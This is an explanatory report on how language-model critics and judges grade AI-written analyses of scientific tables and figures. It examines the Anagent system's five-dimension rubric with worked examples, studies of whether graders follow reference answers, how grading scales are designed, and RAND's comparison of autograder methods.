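# Language-model critics that grade and revise AI-written scientific analysis: what rubric scores measure and where they fail

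## What a rubric-based critic does

A rubric is a list of the qualities a piece of work should have, with a short description of what each score means. The idea comes from schools, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to mark other models' writing against a rubric. A rubric-based critic is a language model that marks a text this way and sends its grades and comments to the model that wrote it, which can then write a better version. The critics in this report mark scientific analysis, meaning the paragraph or so in which a paper explains what one of its tables or figures shows.

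*Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Anagent, a system of four cooperating language models that includes a critic of this kind. The paper prints the instructions (prompts) for all four models, so readers can see what each one receives and must return.

### One pass through Anagent

Guo and colleagues first had one model do the whole job. They gave 60 tables and 60 figures from published papers to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that reads images as well as text, and looked at what went wrong. Given a table of seven settings for a free-electron laser, the model described the numbers and ended by praising the "synergistic balance" among them, which is of no use to a physicist. In other cases it misread plots, invented content or misunderstood a field's terms, so the researchers divided the work.

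| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The table or figure, the task instructions, any context supplied with them | A bulleted plan of subtasks |
| Expert | The same, plus the plan and a list of tools | A summary of the relevant facts it found |
| Writer, first draft | The task, the plan and the expert's summary | A draft analysis |
| Critic | The task, the context, the plan and the draft | Five grades from 0 to 2, and written comments |
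| Writer, revision | All of the writer's earlier input, plus the critic's feedback | A revised analysis |

The planner decides how broad and deep the analysis should be and what background it will need. The expert then has up to five turns, with one tool per turn. Its sixteen tools fetch and parse papers, search arXiv, PubMed and Wikipedia, read text from images and run Python code. The expert's prompt forbids it to answer the task, so it may pass on only a summary of its findings. The writer, which Guo and colleagues call the Solver, turns this material into prose in the source paper's format, including the LaTeX commands for citations. The critic gets one turn and the writer two, so a run contains at most one revision. With Qwen3-VL-4B in all four roles, a run averaged 6.64 model calls.

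Guo and colleagues print one run on a figure from a topology paper, about cutting a piece out of a four-dimensional shape and gluing in another. The planner wrote five instructions, the last of which asked for a single cohesive paragraph of about 902 tokens (the word fragments in which language models measure text). The expert returned ten bullet points on the shapes involved and what gets glued to what. The writer then produced a section heading, a lemma and a proof that runs straight into a passage titled "Additional Information". Guo and colleagues present this as an example of a good analysis. The mathematics may be good, but the output is not the single paragraph that the plan asked for, and a critic that checked format would have objected.

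### AnaBench and its model answers

To test whether the division of labor helps, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark called AnaBench, a fixed set of 63,178 tasks for comparing systems. The tasks come from nine fields, including physics, economics and biomedicine. They host AnaBench on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AnaBench for Scientific Table & Figure Analysis*).

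Each task pairs source material with a reference analysis. The source material is one or more tables or figures that the writer has to explain. The reference analysis, which serves as the model answer, is the expert discussion of that material by the paper's own authors. The benchmark's software copied this discussion word for word, and no language model wrote or edited any of it. Guo and colleagues later asked three specialists in each of six fields to rate 50 reference analyses per field on Anagent's five criteria, and the overall rating was 93.78 percent.

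The held-out test set contains 7,319 tasks, all from papers published in 2025 so that the answers would be less likely to appear in the tested models' training data. This protection weakens over time, since the training data of a model trained in 2026 may well include those papers.

I would be a mistake to treat the authors' prose as the only right answer.

The authors knew things that are not in the table, and many reference analyses draw on other sections of the paper or on other papers. A different expert could write an equally good analysis with a different emphasis. Another concern is that a run could in principle find its own reference analysis, because the analysis is published and the expert agent can fetch papers from arXiv and PubMed.

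### Measuring and steering

A grader is any language model that scores an analysis against a rubric. It can serve as a judge, whose scores go into a results table and are never shown to the writer, or as a critic, whose scores and comments go back to the writer for a revision.

Both work from a rubric. A dimension is one quality that gets its own grade. Anagent's rubric has five: accuracy, completeness, format, clarity and faithfulness. An anchor is the sentence that defines a score level, such as "1 = some key analyses missing". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a rubric like Anagent's analytic because it grades several dimensions separately. The survey contrasts this with holistic grading, which gives one overall verdict, and with atomic rubrics, which break quality into yes-or-no items.

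Faithfulness means different things in different rubrics. Ordinarily, an analysis is faithful if the source material supports every claim in it. Under Anagent's rubric, the reference analysis must cover the claims or at least make them reasonable to infer, so a true observation absent from the paper's own analysis could fail.

Guo and colleagues gave the judge and the critic the same five criteria and scale but different inputs. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, receives the reference analysis and the analysis under evaluation, and its printed prompt has no slot for the table or figure. The critic receives the task, the context, the plan and the draft, but no reference analysis. It has to work without one because anyone who already had an expert analysis would not need a draft, but this makes its job harder. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych,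 2026) cites work by Jourdan and colleagues (2025) on revised scientific text, in which model graders without a reference had difficulty interpreting task-specific criteria.

Using one rubric for both grading and revision saves labor, since a good rubric takes effort to write. More importantly, a rubric split into dimensions shows the writer where to look. A writer who gets a 1 for completeness knows what to work on, which wouldn't be clear from an overall 6 out of 10. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 method called TICK, in which a model turns an instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, answers them for its own draft and uses the answers to revise. The same checklists also improved measurement, since human graders who were given them agreed with one another substantially more often.

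When the critic and the judge share a rubric, the evaluation is partly circular. If both overlook the same kind of error, the writer can satisfy them and raise the score without fixing it.

A judge's typical failure is inconsistency, such as giving the same analysis a 2 on Monday and a 1 on Tuesday. Researchers check for this with test-retest agreement, which is how often a grader gives the same grade when asked the same question twice. Critics typically fail by prompting a harmful revision, which makes a correct or good passage worse. An average score can hide many of these if other passages improve. Guo and colleagues found that small models without special training can do worse with a critic than without one.

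### Why free text needs a grader

A short program can check an answer that is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but not one written in prose. The traditional alternative is a text-similarity formula, which scores an analysis by how much its words or meaning overlap with those of a reference analysis.

Guo and colleagues use six such formulas and average them. Three look at the words themselves:

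- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the longer text.
- BLEU counts how many of the analysis's short runs of words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for brevity.
- Word overlap divides the number of distinct words that the texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together.

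The other three are meant to capture meaning. METEOR matches single words but accepts synonyms and paraphrases. Cosine similarity turns each text into a long list of numbers and compares the lists, which should be similar when the texts have similar content. The SciBERT score does much the same token by token, using a language model trained on scientific papers.

Counting shared words can score a wrong sentence above a correct one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the reference analysis reads "Accuracy falls by half once the noise level passes 0.3". One model correctly writes "Beyond a noise level of 0.3 the method loses half its accuracy". Another writes "Accuracy doubles once the noise level passes 0.3", which is badly wrong. On the word-overlap formula, the correct sentence shares 6 of 16 distinct words with the reference and scores 0.38, while the wrong one shares 7 of 11 and scores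 0.64. The meaning-based formulas should give the paraphrase a higher score, but they also measure closeness, so they can still give a high score to a sentence that means the opposite of the reference.

GPT-4.1-mini working alone averages only 10.54 percent on the three word-based formulas and 45.18 percent on the three meaning-based ones, according to Guo and colleagues' project page, *ANAGENT For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026). A score of 10 could mean either a poor analysis or a sound one in different words. The topology answer with the stray "Additional Information" scored 72.41 percent overall, against an average of roughly 29 percent for Anagent without extra training, perhaps because it stayed very close to the paper's own wording. Liu, Iter and colleagues note in *G-EVAL* (2023) that BLEU and ROUGE correlate rather weakly with human judgments, especially on tasks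 that call for creativity and diversity.

Formulas cost almost nothing to run, so Guo and colleagues could use them on the whole test set. With Qwen3-VL-4B, a single model averaged 26.76 percent. The same model with all the tools but no planner, expert or critic fell to 22.87 percent, and the full team of four reached 28.73 percent. A two-point gap is meaningful only across thousands of tasks, and even then it is only a difference in how closely the output resembles the authors' prose.

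Experts can read for meaning, but their time is scarce. Guo and colleagues' expert study covered 600 analyses across six fields, fewer than a tenth of the number of tasks in the test set, and they list the cost of expert assessment as a limitation. A language-model judge falls somewhere in between. It cost them about $45 per 100 analyses, so they had it grade a random 300 tasks for each system. At that rate, grading all 7,319 would have cost around $3,300 per system.

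Reading for meaning is also harder in scientific writing than in everyday prose. Şahinuç and colleagues argue that developers tune general-purpose graders with fixed criteria on tasks such as chat, mathematics and coding, whereas scientific writing needs different criteria for different tasks. Even a single text may need several criteria. For example, a paper's related-work section can describe every cited study correctly but omit how the new paper differs from them, so a grader has to assess the descriptions and the comparison separately.

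### History

Researchers developed methods for grading with prompted models in 2023. In *G-Eval*, published that March, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and then filled in a form with its scores. Critique-and-revise loops date from the same year. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and revise it. Itemized expert rubrics reached a large scale in 2025 with HealthBench, a medical benchmark. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations.

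## What each of the five dimensions asks

The five questions in Anagent's judge and critic prompts overlap in practice, so one mistake can lower two or three of a draft's grades. Some of the questions also require evidence that the grader's prompt has no field for.

| Evidence | Judge's template | Critic's template | Where a grader needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table or figure | No field | Part of the task | Accuracy, completeness, faithfulness |
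| The reference analysis | Yes | No field | Faithfulness, as the prompt words it |
| The task requirements | No field | Yes | Format |
| Context, including the expert's findings | No field | Yes | Completeness, faithfulness |
| The analysis under evaluation | Yes | Yes | Everything |

It is unclear whether the judge also received the table or figure. The first lines of its prompt read as though one was attached, and a program can attach an image without a field for it in the text. The code would settle this, but in April 2026 Guo and colleagues' repository still had "Coming soon" where the code should be.

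The critic's inputs include the facts that the expert gathered and the writer used. If the expert misread a paper, the writer may repeat the error and the critic may treat it as well supported.

### A laser table and a fluent answer

The free-electron laser table from Guo and colleagues' early trials makes a good test case. A free-electron laser produces light by sending fast electrons through an undulator, a row of magnets that shakes them from side to side. The table lists seven settings of one such machine in Zeuthen, Germany:

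| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Beam momentum | 17 MeV/c |
| Charge per bunch of electrons | 2 nC |
| Emittance (how far the beam spreads) | 4 mm mrad |
| Peak current | 112 A |
| Undulator period | 3 cm |
| Undulator parameter (strength of the magnets) | 3.47 |
| Resonant frequency | 3 THz |

Qwen3-VL-8B wrote four sentences about it, which repeat all seven values and praise most of them. It calls the configuration good for "high-brightness performance", the pulse "compact, high-current" and the beam "well-collimated". Guo and colleagues noted that the summary was shallow, dwelt on the numbers and missed the core findings.

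The table comes from a paper by Li and Krasilnikov (2025), *Impact of local bunching factors in single-pass THz free electron lasers*. This kind of laser amplifies a small initial signal, which in short-wavelength machines comes from shot noise, the random unevenness of a stream of separate particles. Li and Krasilnikov show that at terahertz frequencies the shape of the electron bunch matters far more. The light has a wavelength of 100 micrometers, long enough for the current to change noticeably within a single wavelength, and that slope starts the emission. Their simulations of the machine produced pulses of 7 microjoules with shot noise alone and 308 microjoules with the actual current profile. The real machine produced nearly 100 microjoules, after correcting for losses on the way to the detector, so the first simulation was too low by a factor of about fourteen and the second too high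 by a factor of three.

Guo and colleagues do not publish grades for the model's four sentences. I assigned the grades below on Anagent's 0-to-2 scale, and another careful reader could differ by a point on some of them.

### Accuracy

For accuracy, the grader decides whether the analysis correctly reflects what the table or figure explicitly presents, "without distortion or omission". The prompt gives reported values, trends, stated findings and observed patterns as examples of this content.

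A judge needs the table itself to check this, and the reference analysis is a poor substitute. For the laser table, the reference is presumably the paragraph in which Li and Krasilnikov introduce the settings. That paragraph gives the momentum, the charge and the frequency but not the other four values. A judge who had only that paragraph could not tell whether a peak current of 112 amperes was right or should have been 1,120.

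The laser text gets a 2 because all seven values are correct. The only doubtful phrase is "high-current", since Li and Krasilnikov describe a peak current of 100 amperes as reduced and contrast it with a laser that runs at 2,500. The table contains no judgment about whether 112 amperes is high, so the phrase distorts nothing explicit and fits better under faithfulness, though a strict grader might call it a distortion and give a 1.

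The word "omission" causes more trouble, because completeness also covers what a writer leaves out. Guo and colleagues print an Anagent answer about two tables from game theory, which compare methods of sharing a group's gains by the percentage of cases left unfinished. The answer reports the first table correctly. Of the methods in that table, the Shapley value has the highest rate at 1.93 percent, followed by the Banzhaf value at 1.89. The writer concludes that the Shapley value needs significantly more computing resources than the other methods. A gap of 0.04 percentage points is weak support for that conclusion, and the answer leaves out the second table, where the order reverses, with Banzhaf at 0.75 percent and Shapley at 0.43.

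Under Anagent's wording, this one oversight can lower three grades: accuracy, because the writer omitted reported values; completeness, because the reversal is an important finding; and faithfulness, because the conclusion about computing resources is unfounded. The feedback would then list three problems where there is one. Removing "or omission" from the accuracy question would eliminate most of the overlap, because accuracy would then cover only the statements the writer made, leaving omissions to completeness.

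### Completeness

Completeness is about whether the analysis develops the interpretations and conclusions "implied by" the table or figure without missing anything important. It is meant to differ from accuracy by covering what follows from a table rather than what the table contains, but what follows depends on how much the reader knows.

The laser table does imply the paper's main point, for a reader with the right formula. Li and Krasilnikov derive a condition under which the slope of the current outweighs shot noise somewhere in a bell-shaped bunch. In simplified form it is

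(2πσ/λ)³ < 1.84 N

where σ is the length of the bunch (its standard deviation), λ is the wavelength of the light and N is the number of electrons. The charge of 2 nC corresponds to about 12.5 billion electrons. Charge and peak current together give a σ of about 2.1 millimeters, and 3 THz corresponds to a λ of 0.1 millimeters. The left side then comes to about 2.4 million and the right side to 23 billion. The condition holds by a factor of nearly 10,000, and all of the inputs are in the table. A physicist who had read the paper's theory section could have written that. Someone who saw only the seven rows could not reasonably have done so.

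A grader therefore needs some outside standard for which findings are key. The judge uses the reference analysis as that standard, with instructions to consider "semantic similarity and information coverage" when comparing the two texts. This makes completeness largely a measure of how much of the paper's own passage the writer reproduced. That works well when the passage discusses results. But Li and Krasilnikov's paragraph mostly describes the equipment, with the main point in a single clause, and a judge that applies its instructions literally could lower a writer's score for leaving out the four groups of focusing magnets between the accelerator and the undulator.

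The critic has no such passage, so it has to use the surrounding context and the expert's findings to work out which conclusions matter. If the expert never retrieved the theory section, the critic is unlikely to notice that the draft lacks that section's result.

The laser text gets a 0 on completeness. It doesn't compare the bunch with the wavelength, explain how the emission starts or mention the energy of the pulses. It does infer from the undulator's design that the resonance is at 3 THz, and a lenient grader might give it a 1 for that.

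Models commonly seem to report correct numbers without stating the main point. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge six open models working alone, and all six scored lower on completeness than on the other four dimensions. Qwen3-VL-8B, which wrote the laser text, scored 31 percent on completeness and 74 percent on format.

### Format and clarity

Format errors are those that "violate the task requirements", and the prompt's examples are incorrect structure, typographical errors and improper formatting. A grader can find typographical errors just by reading the text, but to find the others it has to know what the task required, such as LaTeX cross-references or a particular length.

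The critic receives these requirements, but the judge's template has no field for them. A judge can see from the reference analysis what markup the paper uses, but not that a task called for one paragraph of about 902 tokens, as the topology run did. A paper's prose is also an imperfect guide to format. Li and Krasilnikov's paragraph, for example, cites the wrong table for the laser's settings.

The laser text gets a 2 for format because it is one tidy paragraph with no typos. It would get a lower grade if the task had required, for example, a cross-reference to the table.

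Clarity covers whether the analysis is clearly put, properly structured and logically coherent, "with sound scientific writing throughout". It is the one dimension that a grader can mostly assess from the text alone. In one of Guo and colleagues' failure cases, Qwen3-VL-4B described two figures about a crop-spraying drone and wrote that the drone descends when it nears a patch of diseased plants. It then wrote that a sharp rise in altitude was a sign that the drone was treating such a patch. Guo and colleagues print the passage as an example of repetition, and it does repeat the sentence about the rise almost word for word. The contradiction is a more serious fault, and a grader could find it without seeing either figure. The grader would need the figures to decide which statement is wrong, and would then be judging accuracy.

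Clarity also overlaps with format, because the format question includes "incorrect structure" and the clarity question includes "properly structured". A stray heading in the middle of a proof could count against both. None of the five questions explicitly covers wordiness, so a grader who wants to penalize it has to do so under "sound scientific writing".

The laser text gets a 1 for clarity. Its sentences are grammatical and come in a sensible order, from the beam to the undulator to the output. But the closing praise of a "synergistic balance" is too vague for a physicist to check, and it refers to current density where the table lists peak current, a different quantity.

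### Three readings of faithfulness

The faithfulness question is about hallucinated, or made-up, information, which the prompt describes as "never covered, analyzed, and inferred in the ground-truth analysis" (the reference analysis). Under a note in the prompt, mentions of other parts of the paper or of other papers count as grounded, and so do reasonable inferences, as long as they follow from "the given information" in a way that the reference analysis covers. The anchor for a score of 2 is "fully reasonable".

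This wording leaves room for three different tests:

- **Source reading:** the source material supports the claim.
- **Reference reading:** the reference analysis contains the claim or leads to it.
- **Plausibility reading:** the claim seems reasonable to the grader.

Guo and colleagues seem to have intended the source reading, since elsewhere in the paper they describe the aim as "strict grounding in available evidence". The question is closest to the reference reading, and the anchor for a score of 2 is closest to the plausibility reading. The difference is easy to miss because many claims pass all three tests or fail all three. Two claims about the laser show the difference.

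| Claim | Source reading | Reference reading | Plausibility reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Each bunch lasts at least about 18 picoseconds" (true, but not in the authors' paragraph) | Passes: 2 nC divided by 112 A | Fails, unless the grader accepts it as an inference | Probably passes |
| "The emission starts from shot noise" (false for this machine, true of many others) | Fails: nothing in the table supports it, and the paper argues the opposite | Fails: the authors' paragraph does not contain it | Passes |

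The grader judges both claims correctly only under the source reading. This reading is also the most demanding, because the grader must have the table or paper and understand it. Under the reference reading, a writer loses marks for a correct calculation that the authors did not print. This discourages original observations, which are much of what a scientist would want from a second analysis of the same table. Under the plausibility reading, the grader accepts a familiar falsehood, and new research is where familiar beliefs are most likely to be wrong.

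Here the critic's question refers to a ground-truth analysis that its template doesn't include, so the critic can't apply the reference reading. It may instead rely on the source, which would be an improvement, or on what it learned in training. Either way, it can approve a claim that loses the writer a mark when the judge checks the claim against the reference.

The laser text gets a 1 for faithfulness because several of its adjectives are ungrounded, although its numbers are grounded. The table contains nothing about the spectrum, so "high spectral purity" has no support. "High-current" is plausible but misleading. "High-brightness" appears in neither the table nor the authors' paragraph, but the full title of a companion paper on the same machine, *First high peak and average power single-pass THz FEL* (2024), ends with "high brightness photoinjector", the part that produces the electrons.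 The model's phrase is probably true, but a grader with only the table or the reference could not know that. On the plausibility reading, the whole text could earn a 2.

### Does a grader follow the reference it is given?

The plausibility reading would be a problem mainly for critics if judges always followed their references. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thirteen language models do. For questions with short factual answers, the study replaced the reference answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Each model then graded two candidate answers against the replacement. A grader that follows instructions should accept the false candidate, which matches the replacement, and reject the true one.

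On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5 percent of candidates correctly with the original references and 49.8 percent with randomly chosen wrong ones. A grader that rejected every candidate would score 50 percent. Across the models, accuracy fell most on candidates that matched the wrong reference, which the graders often rejected despite the match. When the wrong reference was plausible, GPT-4o graded 77.1 percent correctly.

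Lee and colleagues also tried wrong references that matched the grader's own mistaken answer. The drop almost disappeared, so the models could follow a reference as long as it agreed with what they had learned in training. Step-by-step reasoning prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

Newer models did much better in the same test. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent on the randomly changed science questions. A version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering scored 85.2 percent, against 49.3 for the ordinary version. *Task Matters* (2025), however, reports from a hand check of 50 graded answers that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge, and suggests that stronger models could be worse. It bases that suggestion on GPT-5.2's behavior on a related task, not its grading. Lee and colleagues measured grading directly, so their result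 for GPT-5 deserves more weight.

Neither study used anything like a full scientific analysis, and Lee and colleagues made their references false on purpose. AnaBench's references are the authors' own words, so they should conflict with what a judge has learned mainly when a paper contradicts older ones, as the laser paper does. A judge that has learned the usual account of free-electron lasers might accept "the emission starts from shot noise" even when given the authors' explanation. How often this happens with GPT-4.1-mini, Anagent's judge, is unknown, because Lee and colleagues tested the larger GPT-4.1.

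### Other names and other lists

Guo and colleagues use a second set of names for the five dimensions in the main text of their paper and in the results of their expert study. The paper doesn't explain how the two sets correspond. The scores suggest how to match them, because GPT-4.1-mini judged Qwen3-VL-4B working alone under both sets of names, on different samples of tasks.

| Name in the prompts | Score (%) | Other name | Score (%) |
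|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.50 | Analysis consistency | 48.23 |
| Completeness | 28.50 | Query-analysis alignment | 29.32 |
| Format | 68.33 | Format correctness | 70.22 |
| Clarity | 67.17 | Knowledge utilization | 67.63 |
| Faithfulness | 57.00 | Grounding accuracy | 55.37 |

The numbers match closely enough that these are probably the same five dimensions, but some of the second names are misleading. By elimination, "knowledge utilization" must be clarity, although it sounds like a check on whether the writer used the right background facts. "Query-analysis alignment" corresponds to completeness, and the prompt for that dimension concerns missing findings rather than whether the writer answered the question. The names in the prompts are the safer guide because the graders read those.

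*YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) uses nine criteria instead of five to grade answers to scientific questions, including a separate one for conciseness. Its grader receives the abstracts from which the model wrote its answer, and an answer counts as correct if it represents those abstracts correctly. The criterion does not mention a reference answer.

*CollabSciReM* (Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer, 2026) uses a critic to score research conversations on accuracy, completeness, clarity and format, much as Anagent does, but also on justification, logical flow and novelty. A justification score would have been useful for the laser text, where the model calls the beam well collimated and the current high without comparing either with another machine.

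## How a 0-to-2 scale is written and turned into a score

The five questions produce grades only once a rubric also describes what earns each number. Anagent's judge and critic both work from the same fifteen anchors:

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mostly inaccurate | partially accurate | fully accurate |
| Completeness | most key analyses missing | some key analyses missing | all key analyses present |
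| Format | many format errors | some format errors | no format error |
| Clarity | poorly written | moderately clear | clear and coherent |
| Faithfulness | mostly hallucinated | partially hallucinated | fully reasonable |

The grader writes out its reasoning and then gives all five grades in one reply. Guo and colleagues instruct the grader to rate "the overall quality" from 0 to 2, but the reply form has no place for an overall grade. The overall score in their results is the average of the five grades.

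### What three levels can express

Only flawless work earns a 2 for accuracy, completeness or format, so work of widely varying quality gets a 1. For example, an analysis that should contain ten key findings gets a 1 for completeness whether it omits one or four. If "most" means more than half, it still gets a 1 when it omits five.

This is less of a problem for a judge than for a critic. A judge's grades are averaged over hundreds of analyses, and a better writer will raise some of those analyses to a higher grade, so the average still rises. A critic grades a single draft. If the writer's revision cuts the number of missing findings from four to one, most of the problem is fixed, but the grade stays at 1 and only the critic's written comments can show the improvement.

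Neighboring anchors also overlap. An analysis with a third of its statements right is both "mostly inaccurate" and "partially accurate", so two careful graders could justify different grades. The anchors for accuracy, completeness and faithfulness are based on proportions, while those for format are based on the number of errors, so a long analysis is more likely to lose a format mark than a short one with the same error rate. The anchors also don't separate serious mistakes from trivial ones, so a slip in the last decimal of a minor value and a reversed main result can both leave an analysis "partially accurate".

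### A completeness anchor that graders can count

Graders who disagree about completeness may have different findings in mind, or they may disagree about whether a vague mention counts, or about where "some" ends and "most" begins. A version that settles all of this is longer, but not by much:

- Use the saved list of three to six key findings for this table or figure. Each is one claim that a reader needs in order to know what the results mean.
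- Count a finding as present if the analysis states the claim. Repeating the numbers behind it is not enough.
- If the writer states a finding wrongly, count it as present here and lower the accuracy grade instead.
- 2 = every finding is present. 1 = at least half are present, but not all. 0 = fewer than half are present.

The boundaries are the same as Anagent's, as long as "most" means more than half, but two graders with the same list would now count the same things.

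The laser paragraph, which could have earned a 0 or a 1 for completeness, shows the effect. A list for that table might contain four findings: the undulator's design puts the resonance at 3 THz, the electron bunch is much longer than the wavelength, the slope of the current starts the emission, and the pulses reach nearly 100 microjoules. The paragraph has only the first, so it gets a 0. If the list left out the pulse energy because it isn't in the table, the paragraph would have one of three findings and still get a 0.

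This shifts the disagreement to what belongs on the list. For a benchmark, an expert or a model can write the list once from the reference analysis and reuse it for every system. A critic has no reference analysis, so it would have to write the list from the task and the context. It should write the list before reading the draft, or the draft will influence which items it includes, and it should use the same list for any later revision.

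Some evidence supports writing criteria for each task. Chen and colleagues report that Pathak and colleagues (2025) graded computer code far better with a rubric for each question than with general criteria. Chen and colleagues also cite Huynh and colleagues (2026), who found that representative examples increased agreement between human and model graders, while too much complexity reduced it. Adding one worked example to the anchor above would probably help more than adding more rules.

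### Two levels, three, six or eleven

With only two levels, a grader must score a half-complete analysis as either 0 or 100 percent, an error of 50 percentage points. If the levels are evenly spaced, the largest rounding error is 25 points on a 0-to-2 scale, 12.5 on a five-level scale, 10 on a 0-to-5 scale and 5 on a 0-to-10 scale.

Adding levels to a scale is useful only if graders can tell neighboring ones apart, and it is hard to write down what separates a 6 from a 7 for clarity. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the grades that people and several language models gave the same material on three scales. The people agreed well with one another on each scale, and so did the models. Agreement between people and models was lower and depended on the scale. When the benchmarks were pooled, it was highest on the 0-to-5 scale and lowest on the 0-to-10 scale, and most of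 the individual models followed the same trend. The pattern varied by benchmark, but agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale in most cases.

This is a good reason to avoid a 0-to-10 scale, but it doesn't support choosing 0 to 2 over 0 to 5. A new rubric could reasonably use 0 to 5 if all six levels have usable anchors.

One way to write six usable anchors is to describe what a reader could do with the text at each level. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) does this for documents that bankers prepare with language models. A 5 is ready for use, a 4 needs minor edits or spot checks, and a 3 is something a reviewer can act on after verifying specific claims. A 2 can't go to a reviewer without a warning, a 1 needs redoing, and a 0 would damage the sender's credibility. A scientist could apply similar levels to an analysis of a table without deciding how much counts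 as "some". The disadvantage is that a score of 1 doesn't identify what the writer needs to fix.

A single yes-or-no question captures little detail, but it is easy to answer consistently, and the answers to several can be added up to form a fine scale. Chen and colleagues describe work by Mallinar and colleagues (2026), who broke graded scales into yes-or-no criteria and kept only those relevant to each question. Graders then agreed with one another significantly more often.

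### Checklists and separate calls

A checklist can also have three levels per item. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a grading method in which a model turns a human-written rubric into a checklist once, and the grader uses that checklist unchanged for every text. The grader marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that evidence where it can. For each trait, such as organization, a program adds up the item grades and divides by twice the number of items, which gives a score from 0 to 1. A trait with five items has eleven possible scores, compared with three for a single item.

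Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with simpler methods on two sets of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts written from structured data. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Testing four grader models on the four datasets gave sixteen comparisons.

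No simple method was best on every dataset. On the essays, grading each trait in a separate call beat both a single overall score and a checklist in seven of eight comparisons. On the other two datasets, the checklist did best in five of eight comparisons. With GPT-4o as the grader, for example, separate calls scored 0.49 and the checklist 0.45 on one essay set, but on the summaries separate calls scored only 0.09 and the checklist 0.33.

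RULERS beat all the simpler methods in fourteen of the sixteen comparisons, but it had an advantage because Hong and colleagues adjusted its scores using 200 human-graded examples. They then gave the simpler methods the same adjustment, using GPT-4o-mini. On one essay set, agreement for the method that gives a single overall score rose from 0.46 to 0.54, still well below RULERS at 0.71. On the summaries, it reached 0.37 against 0.40 for RULERS, a difference within the margin of error. Structure therefore helped a lot with essays but little with summaries. When they let the grader reinterpret the rubric each time instead of using the fixed checklist, agreement fell by between 0.02 and 0.07 on the four datasets. Some of those drops are small relative to the uncertainty, but all four favor keeping the checklist fixed.

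Separate calls repeat input that a checklist in one call includes only once. For Anagent's judge, five separate calls would mean sending the reference analysis and the new analysis five times. But they would also prevent the grader's impression of one dimension from affecting its score on the next, so that, for example, it would not mark an analysis down for accuracy because the prose is clumsy.

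Chen and colleagues cite a study by Zhang (2026) in which graders who gave one overall verdict from a detailed rubric did better than graders who checked items one at a time, on tasks where completeness mattered. A grader who is checking whether item 4 is present may never notice that the analysis ignores an entire table.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, tested whether elaborate grading methods are worth the trouble. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five:

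- **Single rubric:** the model gets the experts' rubric as written and grades in one call.
- **List of items:** the model answers yes or no for each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the answers.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with a role for the grader, decision steps and examples.
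- **Prompt optimization:** a program called DSPy tries out versions of the prompt and looks for the one with the smallest error on artificial practice answers.

They tried these on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. From PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays by school students, they used 235 essays graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench has 596 replies to harmful requests, and each reply's grade, from 0 to 3, is the number of its three graders who thought the model had complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialized biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, graded from 0 to 6.

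The measure was the average distance between the model's grade and the experts' grade, as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.12 means that grades were off by 12 percent of the scale on average. The results for GPT-4.1, the strongest grader overall, were as follows:

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
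| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Prompt optimization | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every benchmark. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default, and for a strong model this seems right, but the evidence is less uniform than their title suggests. Their significance tests compared each of the five methods with a weaker grader, not with one another. The single rubric cut that grader's error by 9 to 25 percentage points. On HarmBench, the gap between the single rubric and criteria decomposition is far too large to be chance. On BioTAQ, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.086 to 0.163 for the single rubric and 0.096 to 0.201 for criteria decomposition, so either could be better.

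Some of the worst results also look more like broken prompts than slightly worse grading. On TwistDNA, four of the five models had exactly the same error, 0.188, with the optimized prompt. Different models are unlikely to have the same error on 70 logs unless the prompt led them all to give nearly the same grades whatever the logs contained. Metaprompting on HarmBench shows a similar pattern, with four models at 0.436 or 0.437. Dev and colleagues suggest that prompt optimization fitted the artificial practice answers too closely. These failures are a reason not to let a model rewrite a rubric unchecked, but they are much weaker evidence against having a person rewrite one vague anchor by hand.

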